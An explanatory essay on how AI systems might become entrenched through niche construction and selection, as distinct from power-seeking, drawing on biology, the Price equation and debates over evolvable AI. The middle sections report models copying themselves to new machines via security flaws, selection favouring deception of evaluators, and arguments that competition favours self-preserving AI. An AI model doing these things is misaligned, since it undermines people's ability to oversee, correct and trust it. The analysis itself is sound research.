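# How AI systems can entrench themselves without intending to, and how to tell this from power-seeking

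## What is niche construction, and what would it mean for an AI system?

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change the natural selection that acts on them or other organisms. The usual example is the earthworm, which lives on land but has a body much like a freshwater worm's and dries out easily. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that earthworms survive because their burrowing keeps the ground moist, by changing the structure of the soil and leaving a layer of mucus behind. This is much of the reason they have adapted to dryness less than one would expect after millions of years on land.

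Something similar could happen around a piece of software. Suppose a housing office starts using a chatbot to draft letters to tenants. Within two years, the staff have saved several hundred prompts that work well with that chatbot and redesigned their forms around the fields it handles best, and the people who knew the old letter templates have retired. Then a rival chatbot comes out that writes better letters. An office that had never used either product would choose the rival, but this one may well keep the first chatbot because its prompts, forms and habits all fit it. Nobody set out to protect the first chatbot, and the chatbot had no goal of staying.

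That outcome is unplanned entrenchment, in which a system's effects on its surroundings make it harder to replace, though nothing in the system aims at that. A system is harder to replace when it has a higher switching cost, which is what a user or organisation must spend or lose to replace it with another. For the housing office, this would include the weeks of rewriting prompts and the bad letters sent out in the meantime.

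Niche construction differs from popularity, vendor lock-in and power-seeking. If every office uses a chatbot because it writes the best letters, and would drop it as soon as a better one appeared, the chatbot is popular. Its position depends on its quality, not on any change it has made to the offices. Vendor lock-in does make switching harder, but the company does this deliberately, for example by storing customers' records in a format that no competitor can read. Niche construction and lock-in can also mix. A company may notice that saved prompts keep its customers from leaving, and only then decide to make prompts hard to export. In power-seeking, the system itself acts to gain or keep influence, resources or continued operation because these serve its goals.

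An office that cannot get rid of its chatbot might look much the same from the outside in each of these cases. That makes niche construction theory attractive, because it describes how effects on the surroundings can accumulate without anyone having planned them. Biologists developed the theory for organisms such as worms, snails and beavers, and no founding paper extends it to AI, so each part needs its own justification before we apply it to AI systems.

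### Organisms and environments as a pair of equations

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the idea its best-known form in 1983, with two pairs of differential equations. Let O stand for the state of the organisms and E for the state of their environment. The conventional picture, as Lewontin drew it, is

dO/dt = f(O, E)
dE/dt = g(E)

Organisms change in a way that depends on what they are like and on what surrounds them, while the environment changes according to its own laws. Lewontin kept the upper equation and replaced the lower one:

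dO/dt = f(O, E)
dE/dt = g(O, E)

In niche construction, organisms affect how their environment changes, so each is both cause and effect of the other. The conventional view, in which the environment changes independently of the organisms, is adequate for some parts of the world. A sceptical blog post, Why Evolution Is True's *Niche construction* (2017), gives the example of snow, whose colour does not change when polar bears evolve white coats. Beavers, however, alter their rivers when they evolve the habit of building dams.

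According to the guide to the theory kept by the University of St Andrews, where its leading advocate Kevin Laland has worked, Lewontin was criticizing the habit of studying ecology and evolution separately. He was also criticizing the assumption that organisms' effects on their physical surroundings are too small or too brief to matter. He did not mean that biologists were unaware of those effects. It is easy to fall into a similar habit with software. A buyer who compares two chatbots on a neutral set of letters holds E fixed at its value before anyone deployed either chatbot. This is a fair test of the chatbots, but it does not predict which one the office will still be using after two years.

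When John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988, he also introduced the idea of ecological inheritance, in which organisms pass on a changed environment to later generations and so alter the selection those generations face. A young beaver inherits its parents' genes and also the lake behind their dam, and families of beavers can maintain a dam for decades. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) gives the longer-lasting example of termite mounds, which grow with the colony but may affect the local environment for millennia.

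Some construction leaves no such legacy. Aaby and Ramsey, in *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, point out that nest-building birds and web-building spiders do not build on earlier structures, so their offspring inherit the genetic disposition to build rather than the structures themselves. The distinction applies fairly directly to software. A conversation that a user closes and forgets is gone, but a shared folder of prompts outlasts the version of the chatbot that led people to write them, and the next version is used in an office already set up for it. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) argues that ecological inheritance does not require biology, because it depends on the informational structure of the changed environment and not on the biochemistry of whoever changed it. This seems right, but evidence is still needed to show whether a particular folder of prompts affects which chatbot the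 office keeps.

### By-products, harm, and the ways a niche can change

Much niche construction is a by-product of other behaviour. Certain desert snails eat lichens that grow inside rock, which produces tonnes of soil on which an ecosystem depends. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) gives the further example of seabird droppings, which turn island scrub into grassland. Natural selection did not favour the snails or the seabirds for what their waste does to the landscape.

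A by-product can still help its producer spread. The St Andrews guide describes a model by Silver and Di Paolo in which offspring settle near their parents. As a result, a trait that alters the local environment tends to occur in the same individuals as the genes that do well in the altered environment, and when those genes spread, so does the trait. Biologists say there is selection *of* the trait but no selection *for* it. Unplanned entrenchment could work the same way. A quirk of a chatbot might change the office, other features of the chatbot might suit the changed office, and the quirk would persist along with them.

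Niche construction can also harm the constructor. Aaby and Ramsey use "positive" and "negative" for changes that raise or lower the constructor's own fitness, meaning how well a variant persists or is copied relative to its rivals. Because effects build up, an activity that helps the constructor now may do it severe harm some generations later. Niche construction would work against entrenchment if, for example, the housing office's chatbot made letters so easy to produce that tenants received four a week and stopped reading them, and the office then gave up on automatic letters altogether.

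Aaby and Ramsey also sort niche construction by what changes, using the analogy of a radio whose life is its sound and whose niche is whatever affects that sound. In *constitutive* niche construction, the organism changes itself. A radio that altered its own antenna would receive different stations from the same airwaves, much as a plant copes with drought by rolling up its leaves. In *relational* niche construction, the organism changes only its relation to its environment. A radio on wheels could drive closer to the transmitter, and mice pile together to keep warm. In *external* niche construction, organisms change the environment itself. A group of radios could change what is on the air by setting up a pirate station, as beavers change a stream when they build dams.

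The older classification, by Odling-Smee and colleagues, recognised only physical changes to the environment and moves to a new place. The wider one suits software better, because little of what a chatbot changes is physical. A chatbot changes its own constitution when it accumulates notes about each member of staff. It changes its relations with people, and perhaps their relations with one another, when it becomes the first place everyone takes a question. It changes the external environment when it rewrites the forms. When the chatbot is replaced, the notes may vanish with it and the habit of asking may transfer to the new system within days, but the forms will remain and fit the new system badly.

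### Three criteria

If every effect counts as construction the concept is of little use, and biologists have tried to say when it does some work. Matthews and colleagues proposed three criteria in 2014, which the St Andrews guide sets out:

1. The organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences the selection pressures on some recipient, which may be the constructor or another organism.
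3. The recipient shows a detectable evolutionary response, and the modification caused it.

Meeting criteria 1 and 2 establishes that niche construction is present. Criterion 3 settles whether it has affected evolution.

Almost any widely used AI system will meet the requirement of modifying conditions, and a survey showing that staff have reorganised their work around a chatbot shows only that. Criterion 2 requires a comparison, since a change alters selection only if it alters how well one system does relative to another. The test is to compare how the incumbent and the rival perform in the reorganised office with how they perform in an office that never reorganised. Criterion 3 is met only if the mix of systems in use shifted as a result. This shift doesn't have to involve genes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a cultural form of niche construction in which practices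 alter the selection on other practices, and the response can be purely cultural. But some process does have to retain or copy some systems more than others because of their traits, and whether deployed AI systems undergo such a process is a separate question.

Unplanned entrenchment is narrower than niche construction because the change has to affect the constructor itself or its successors, and it has to favour them.

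Agents can meet one criterion for niche construction without meeting another. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents could use a little energy to secrete a chemical into their neighbourhood. Half of the runs were sham controls, in which the agents executed the same secretion code and used the same energy, but the program never wrote the chemical to the environment. Any difference between the two sets of runs would therefore come from the changed environment alone. Over ten runs of 50,000 generations in each condition, the chemical field averaged 0.48 in the real runs and zero in the sham runs, but the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both. The agents had changed their surroundings, but this made no difference to how they evolved. The result comes from one artificial world whose agents had a limited genetic alphabet, so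 it doesn't show that niche construction generally has no effect on evolution. The design is still useful as a model, because most accounts of AI systems reshaping their users lack a sham control.

### A worked example with two variants

A small model shows what has to be true for construction to pay. Two variants, A and B, compete for shares of a population; they could be two chatbots competing for offices. B has fitness 1. A has fitness

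w = 0.95 + 0.2R

where R is a resource that A produces and that helps only A. With no resource around, A is 5% worse than B. If p is A's share of the population, its share in the next round is

p′ = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

and the resource follows

R′ = 0.8R + 0.2p

so that a fifth of the stock decays each round while A adds to it in proportion to its share. The rule for p′ plays the part of Lewontin's f. The rule for R′ is his g, and the p inside it is the dependence on organisms that the conventional picture leaves out. The numbers are arbitrary and estimate nothing about real chatbots.

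If p starts at 0.5 and R at 0, A's share drops to 0.475/0.975, or 48.7%, in the first round, and R rises to 0.1. A's share keeps falling until R passes 0.25, where 0.95 + 0.2R reaches 1. That happens in round 4, with A's share down to 47.5%. The share then grows, passing half again in round 10 and three quarters in round 29.

| Round | R | A's fitness | A's share if R helps only A | A's share if R helps both |
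|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.950 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.007 | 47.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.037 | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.062 | 62.4% | 27.6% |
| 30 | 0.70 | 1.090 | 77.2% | 19.0% |

(The columns for R and for A's fitness belong to the case in which R helps only A.)

An observer who stopped watching at round 4 would have concluded that A was dying out. With the same traits, A can recover or die out depending on its starting share. If A's share p held steady, R would settle where R = 0.8R + 0.2p, which gives R = p. A then beats B when 0.95 + 0.2p is greater than 1, so it needs a share above 25%. Below that, A is too rare to maintain enough of the resource to offset its handicap. If the environment starts empty, the threshold is slightly higher because A loses share while the resource builds up. A just recovers from a starting share of 30% and dies out from 28%.

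Once A has taken over completely, R is 1 and A's fitness is 1.15. A newcomer that cannot use the resource now needs a fitness above 1.15 to get in, although A's fitness without the resource is only 0.95. This gap of 0.2 represents entrenchment in the model. If A stopped producing the resource, the stock would shrink by a fifth each round, but A would keep its edge over B for seven more rounds because of the remaining stock, which is its ecological inheritance.

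If the resource helps both variants equally, B's fitness becomes 1 + 0.2R. A is then 0.05 behind at every level of R, and its share falls in every round, as the last column of the table shows. A still builds the resource, but B benefits from it just as much. Between these extremes, if B gets a fraction k of the benefit, A needs a share above 0.25/(1 − k), and once B can use three quarters of the benefit, no share is large enough. So even when an AI system has greatly improved its surroundings, we can infer little about entrenchment without knowing who else can use the change. For example, staff skill at writing clear instructions is a shared resource because it works with any chatbot, while three hundred prompts tuned to the oddities of one product mostly help that product.

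The shares would follow the same path whether A produced R by accident or on purpose, because the arithmetic does not depend on A's goals. So we cannot tell unplanned entrenchment from power-seeking using only a record of market shares over time.

### What biologists dispute

Niche construction theory has had hostile critics, and some of their objections matter more for AI than others. Both sides agree that organisms change their environments.

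Richard Dawkins objected in 2004 that the term "niche construction" conflates two very different kinds of effect on the environment: by-products of how an organism lives, and engineering, which alters the environment in ways that are adaptive for the engineer. He would allow the name only for engineering. He already used his own term, "extended phenotype", for adaptations that lie outside the body, such as a nest or a dam. He called the temptation to include by-products "little short of pernicious" and wanted the phrase "niche construction" dropped.

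In the St Andrews guide, defenders of niche construction theory reply that they distinguish adaptations from by-products all the time, but that the distinction matters only for some questions. It matters for explaining why beavers build dams, but not for working out how the dams affect everything else in the valley, because the effects are the same either way. They add that biologists almost never know whether a given case of construction is an adaptation, because this is very hard to show.

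Dawkins's distinction between adaptations and by-products depends on whether a trait exists because of its past effects on survival, not on whether anyone intended it. A dam can be an adaptation even though no beaver planned its lineage's future. Similarly, an AI system's entrenching effect could be an accident, or it could be a trait that became common because systems that had it were harder to remove. Neither involves an aim inside the system, so unplanned entrenchment covers both. Finding that selection had favoured an entrenching trait would therefore not show that the system was seeking power. The defenders' practical point also applies to AI. If biologists can seldom tell an adaptation from a by-product after a century and a half of trying, nobody should expect it to be easy with software.

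Scott-Phillips and colleagues give the fullest treatment of the dispute, in a paper that Laland wrote with four sceptics. They set out two accounts of how lactose tolerance spread among adults in populations with a history of dairy farming. The sceptics argue that dairy farming changed the diet, and natural selection then favoured people who could digest milk, because they had more surviving children. On this account, farming changed the environment much as a shift in climate would. Selection, genetic drift, mutation and migration are the processes that change gene frequencies, and niche construction is one of many things that can trigger them. Laland answers that farming differs from a shift in climate because it follows from what people know, continues over generations and responds to its own results. He also notes that biologists working from the standard account long believed, wrongly,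 that the genes had spread before the farming. The sceptics reply that the corrected order of events fits the standard account just as well. They want a prediction that the standard account could not explain, and they do not think anyone has made one.

Proponents and sceptics of niche construction agree that they are partly arguing about what to call an evolutionary process, a question that can be left to biologists. Aaby and Ramsey sensibly treat niche construction as a set of mechanisms that supplements natural selection rather than rivals it. Unplanned entrenchment needs only the feedback in Lewontin's lower equation, and the sceptics accept that this feedback occurs.

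Two other objections are stronger. The first is that niche construction is everywhere, since even the layer of warm air around a mammal counts under the official definition. Aaby and Ramsey reply that selection and drift are everywhere too, and that biologists ignore them where they are weak. This is a fair answer if someone measures how strong the niche construction is, but hardly anyone has done that for AI systems.

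The other disagreement is about whether construction tends to favour the constructor. Sceptics see no reason why it should, since construction includes every effect an organism has on the world. Advocates think it does on average, at least in the short run. They start from the physical premise that a living thing stays alive only by doing directed work on its surroundings, and add that a lineage whose work was harmful on average would disappear. Even if this argument holds for organisms, it transfers badly to a chatbot, which stays running because a company pays for the servers. We therefore can't presume that an AI system's side effects will generally entrench it, because while some will, others will help its competitors or get it switched off.

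The defenders have evidence from a 2020 analysis by Clark and colleagues, which pooled many measurements of selection. According to the St Andrews guide, it found that selection is consistently weaker and less variable when it comes from parts of the environment that organisms regulate than when it comes from parts they don't. What organisms build partly shelters them from selection. If something like this held for software, an office arranged around an entrenched chatbot would also become less sensitive to how good that chatbot is.

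### Where the term has already reached AI

A few recent papers apply the idea to AI directly. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) calls AI agents niche constructors. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which it says reshapes the codebases it works on, "creating new affordances for its own future operation". It reports that the agent makes 21.2 tool calls per task on average, and that its longest uninterrupted runs (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures are good evidence that the agent does a lot to its environment, but they don't show that a codebase it has edited suits the agent better than it suits a competing agent, which criterion 2 would require. Tidier code might help every agent equally, like the shared resource in the two-variant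 example.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes belief systems as the niche constructors. They change whom people trust and what they look at, and so change which further beliefs people will consider. Algorithms that choose what people see strengthen this effect by automating the selection. The beliefs become entrenched, but the recommendation system need not become any harder to replace.

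The most careful statement comes from Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, a mathematical study of which distinctions in the world language models must preserve because of their training. Text written by models enters the data on which later models train, so each generation changes what its successors must adapt to. Dalla Riva calls this a niche-construction problem, and it has the form of an ecological inheritance. The paper cites evidence that performance and diversity can decay from one generation to the next when models train on data they already predict well. Biologists would call this negative niche construction, because it harms later generations. Dalla Riva's theorems treat the environment as fixed and do not model how it changes together with the models. The paper therefore has a version of Lewontin's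 f, which describes how organisms change, but not of g(O, E), which describes how the environment changes.

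## Are deployed AI systems under selection at all?

Niche construction works by changing selection, so it can affect how AI systems evolve only if something selects among them. Biologists usually test for this with three conditions that Lewontin set out in 1970, well before his paired equations. He restated them more abstractly in 1985, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply them to AI. A population evolves by natural selection when it has:

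1. Variation: its members differ from one another.
2. Differences in fitness: some variants survive or reproduce more than others.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness.

These conditions don't require genes or a particular kind of selector. They can be met when a breeder chooses puppies or when a hard winter kills some animals and not others. It is fairly easy to show that AI systems meet them too, but this tells us little until we know what the population consists of and who or what is selecting.

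### Four things that might evolve

The words "AI system" can refer to several different things, and each has its own way of lasting and of multiplying.

| Unit | What counts as persisting | What counts as copying |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Someone keeps the file and runs it | Someone duplicates the file, or trains a new version from it |
| A product | Customers keep using it and the company keeps selling it | New customers adopt it, or a rival imitates it |
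| A line of successive models | The developer keeps releasing new members | One model's data, code or design goes into the next, or into a new line |
| A pattern of text or behaviour | It keeps turning up in outputs or prompts | People repost it, or a later model learns it from its training data |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Computers copy them almost perfectly, which provides heredity but little variation. If a company starts another thousand copies of its chatbot, the population grows, but the copies don't differ in ways that selection could act on. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution for the same reason. Variation appears when people fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose files are free to download.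 People download some variants far more than others, and the popular ones can become starting points for further fine-tuning, so all three conditions for selection hold. With a closed model, only the developer can make copies.

An AI product includes an interface, a price and a set of standing instructions as well as its weights. Boudry and Friederich accept that competing products meet Lewontin's conditions, because new products usually descend from older ones and customers' purchases decide which lines continue. But companies also borrow from each other. Biologists call borrowing between lineages horizontal transmission, and the more of it there is, the harder it is to tell which lineage a trait belongs to. If one company invents a memory feature that keeps customers from leaving and its rivals all add it within months, the feature has spread widely without giving its inventor a lasting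 advantage.

A line of successive models, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, fits the conditions for selection least well. There are few such lines, so chance can easily outweigh selection, and engineers can replace most of a design in a single step. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current language models as "persistence without descent". Retraining carries improvements forward, much as Lamarck thought animals passed on traits they acquired during life, but the models do not reproduce independently.

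Patterns of text vary widely and are easy to copy. A useful prompt, a flattering turn of phrase or a persona (a stable character that a model presents in conversation) can spread between people and models and outlast the weights that first produced it. Copying is less exact here because people reword what they pass on.

Whether deployed AI systems are under selection is a matter of degree. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully variants are copied and how far their success depends on their own features. By that standard, open-weight variants and patterns of text are fairly close to ordinary evolution, while the flagship models of large companies are some distance from it.

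### Who does the selecting

Selection first happens during training, inside a single model, before anyone uses it. A program adjusts the model's weights so that outputs which score well become more likely. The behavioral selection model applies this idea to the motivations a model might develop. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* approvingly quotes Eric Drexler's point that machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. Training favors a disposition that would make a chatbot hard to remove from an office only if that disposition also raises the score.

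Developers choose which of several candidate models to release, and later which to retire. This is close to what Darwin called methodical selection, in which a breeder has a result in mind. Customers choose among products, often thinking only of their immediate needs. This resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed merely by keeping the animals they like. A housing office selects in this way when it renews its AI contract because rewriting three hundred prompts would be tedious. Users who share outputs select among patterns of text, and may favour whatever is funny or startling, which the developer and most customers may not want.

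Switching costs act mainly on customers, and on developers when they decide whether to retire a model. They affect later models only if customers' choices feed back into training. If a company trains its next model on records of which conversations brought people back, a trait that kept customers can pass to that model. Otherwise, customers' choices change how many people use each existing model but don't change the next one. Much of the argument over whether AI "evolves" leaves out this link to training.

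### The Price equation

In 1972 George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ xˢ(z′ − z)

Here z is any trait we can measure, f is a variant's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. The *selection term*, Cov(f / f̄, z), is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, and it is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The *transmission term*, which Harris calls the mutation term, adds up the differences z′ − z, where z′ is the trait value a variant passes on. It weights each variant by xˢ, its share of the population after selection.

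Suppose a company gives three variants of a chatbot to 1,000 users each. The variants differ in how often they end a reply with a question, and the company counts how many users return the next month. The example leaves out new users.

| Variant | Replies ending in a question | Users who return | Share of users before | Share of users after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 33.3% | 28.6% |
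| B | 30% | 70% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 33.3% | 38.1% |

Average fitness is 0.7, so the relative fitnesses are 0.857, 1 and 1.143. A is 0.143 below average in relative fitness and 20 points below average in questions, and C is above average by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations gives 2.86 for A and C and 0 for B. The mean of these products is the selection term, 1.9 percentage points. The chance that a reply users receive ends in a question has therefore risen from 30% to 31.9%. The average return rate has also risen, from 70% to 71%, although nobody has improved any of the chatbots.

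Now suppose that the developer finds the questions irritating and retrains all three variants before the second month to ask a tenth fewer. The rates become 9%, 27% and 45%. The transmission term is then −3.2 points, and the average falls to 28.7%. Users were selecting for the questions, but the retraining lowered the average by more than their selection raised it. Someone who saw only the fall from 30% to 28.7% might wrongly conclude that users disliked the questions. A cut of about 6% would have cancelled the users' effect.

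The selection term is a covariance, so it doesn't show whether the questions caused anyone to return. The table could look the same if C had gone mostly to office workers who log in every day regardless. The company could rule that out by assigning variants at random. Even then, a user who comes back to C because it is better counts the same as one who comes back because C holds two months of her notes. To separate these two reasons, the company would have to let some users move their notes to another variant and count how many switch.

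### Hendrycks's argument, and the dogs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case for worrying about this kind of selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Boudry and Friederich, he argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions because there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and people retain and copy some of their features more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as helping relatives or trading favours, which Hendrycks thinks are unlikely to apply to advanced AI systems. AI systems also go through generations much faster than animals. He concludes that competition will favour systems that preserve themselves and seek dominance. If so, selection would eventually turn unplanned entrenchment into power-seeking.

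Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. Its premise requires only Lewontin's minimal conditions, but the conclusion follows only if selection is blind. Dogs meet the minimal conditions, yet they are mostly meek and obedient because breeders killed the ones that bit people or kept them from breeding. Their test is who controls reproduction. People control it in a *domesticated* population, and a population goes *feral* when it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release. Hendrycks had considered the difference between natural and artificial selection and set it aside as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions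 hold, but say that it strongly affects which traits to expect.

They also point out that a domesticated system need not be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

This seems to me a good answer to Hendrycks's general prediction, but it applies less to entrenchment. Boudry and Friederich mock the idea that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by being cute. That description is needlessly dramatic, but people do keep dogs that they find hard to part with, and they can keep AI systems for the same reason.

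### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry against Boudry

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS, that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Their examples of ecosystem scenarios include Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and where parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

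They don't think that breeding AI systems is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected cattle and maize for traits such as milk and size, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may well affect it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways of escaping it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also object that Boudry and Friederich assume a central breeder. When anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and a company's preference for docile models may not prevail if platforms prefer engaging ones.

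Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary in July, and at greater length in an essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and breeds with no central plan, and their differing wishes pulled the breeds in different directions. Differing wishes likewise make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. Chess programs have been getting stronger for decades and are no harder to control. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, uses tests chosen by its human designers to decide which agents have offspring.

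In the same month, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, pointed out that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which models copied themselves to new machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledged that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argued that they make an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry replied that dog breeders also relied on behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, without knowing anything about genetics.

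Boudry has the stronger case about current systems. The experiments show that models can copy themselves, but an ecosystem scenario also needs copies that differ in heritable ways and compete over many generations. His chess example is weaker, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. He also overstates his case when he writes that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. In an earlier essay, he wrote that deception has negative fitness consequences because companies retrain their models to remove it. A deployed model's behavior can therefore affect what its successors are like, through selection by people.

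His point about many breeders also has a limit when applied to entrenchment. Customers want different things from a chatbot, but nearly all of them would rather avoid the work of switching, and their differing tastes would not cancel out that shared preference.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to turn the disagreement into something an auditor could check by examining a deployment for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist and are passed on, whether anything changes them, whether anything selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. The housing office's chatbot already has prompts that persist, staff who rewrite them and a contract that comes up for renewal, but it cannot start new copies of itself. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep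 lineage records of prompts, memories and model versions, which would supply much of the data needed for the Price equation.

### When the systems design their successors

Harris's model covers a case between breeding and going feral, in which AI systems design their own descendants but people control the fitness function, which is how much computing power each program's descendants receive. The model treats programs as a branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier program, because a redesign can change far more in one step than a mutation can.

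In this model, a program's own fitness matters less than the fitness of its descendants. Suppose one program has fitness 2 but its descendants all have fitness 1, while another program and all its descendants have fitness 1.2. The first lineage doubles and then stays the same size. The second grows by a fifth each generation and overtakes the first in the fourth generation, when it reaches 2.07 times its original size. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor the lineage exponent.

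Fitness does not have to rise. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is slightly worse, there are no alternatives to select among and fitness can fall towards zero. Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only makes exact copies of itself.

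People can control what makes a program fit and still not get what they want. Harris finds that if deceiving evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both. The same reasoning should apply to being hard to replace. If developers gave computing power to whichever systems had the most returning users, and some users returned only because leaving was difficult, the allocation would reward being hard to leave as well as quality. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment, but a count of returning users is objective and would still have this flaw. Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a related result in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* for systems that search among variants of themselves. When the evaluation has the wrong target, more search leads these systems to the wrong behaviour faster.

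Harris's programs do not communicate with one another or adjust their designs to how people behave, so the model leaves out most of what niche construction would involve.

### Does entrenchment need evolution?

A chatbot can be entrenched in a single office, although one office with one chatbot is not a population. Across thousands of offices, the same effect becomes differential persistence, in which some systems last longer than others because of their traits. The worked example above required only differential persistence. The company had the same three sets of weights at the start and the end, and only the number of people using each one changed.

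Some theorists count this as selection. *From episodes to populations* replaces fitness with persistence in the Price equation's selection term, and describes a system in which selection comes only from differences in lifetime. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, go further and replace heredity with "memory", meaning any stability in the mix of variants over time, whatever maintains it.

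They tested the idea in a simulation with two types of unit, A and B, that never reproduce. The environment produces both, and each A unit makes its surroundings more likely to produce more A units. At regular intervals the program wipes out every unit and leaves only their effects on the environment. B started with twice A's production rate, but with unlimited resources A made up 83% of the population after two of these extinctions. In other runs, B units lasted twice as long as A units. B dominated when neither type altered the environment, and lost when only A did. When both types altered it and A was twice as good at it, the two ended up about equally common.

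The simulated extinctions resemble a company withdrawing every running copy of a model while its customers keep their forms and prompts. But the simulation assumes that what A builds leads to more A's, and the customers' forms might work equally well with a rival's model.

Papale and colleagues also use Godfrey-Smith's distinction between *distribution explanations*, of why one existing variant became more common than another, and *origin explanations*, of how a new adaptation came to exist. Differential persistence is enough to explain why offices keep a chatbot that is hard to leave. But suppose a product became steadily harder to leave over five generations of models, without anyone at the company intending it. Explaining that by selection would require fuller Darwinian evolution, with new variation in each generation and some way for the traits that kept customers to reach the next model,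 such as training on records of who came back.

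## Can a learning system come to change its users when nobody asked it to?

If a company trains its chatbot on records of which users came back, the return rate can rise because the chatbot got better or because its users changed. People who disliked it may have left, and those who stayed may have come to want what it offers. Such changes in users are one case of what Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. The shift isn't always bad. A good collision alarm changes the data it receives by making crashes rarer, which is what drivers want.

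A system can change its inputs even when the change earns it nothing. In other cases the change would raise the system's score, but the training method does not respond to that incentive. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden*. They call it *revealed* if the system, given enough capacity and practice, would learn to cause the change more often than chance. A developer can turn a hidden incentive into a revealed one just by changing the training method, without changing how the system is scored.

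### A loop with nothing to gain

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find there, and those records feed the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one colour for each district. Each day the model draws a ball, puts it back, and sends its single officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the model adds another ball of the same colour.

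Ensign and colleagues model predictive policing as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. A ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes, and finding a crime there adds a ball of that district's colour. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time. If the urn starts evenly split, B at first supplies 52.4% of the new balls, which matches its share of crime. But once B holds 52.4% of all the balls, the officer visits it more often, and it supplies 54.8% of the new ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%. If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the share settles at a random value whose odds depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

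They also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, and set the starting balls from police records, which listed 609 incidents in one district and 379 in the other. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first district 56.7% of the time, but in the urn simulation they ended up going there 100% of the time. PredPol, a commercial product that several cities used, also failed to settle at the right share, and its allocations fluctuated wildly across 300 simulated year-long runs.

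Residents report crimes regardless of where patrols go, so their reports move the urn's proportions closer to the true shares of crime. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the paper's formula puts B's share at 53.6%. To remove the rest of the error, the software can discard discoveries in proportion to how often patrols visit each area. If 90% of patrols go to A, it ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. With this correction, the simulated shares settled around the right values. The correction assumes that recorded crime tracks true crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that it doesn't.

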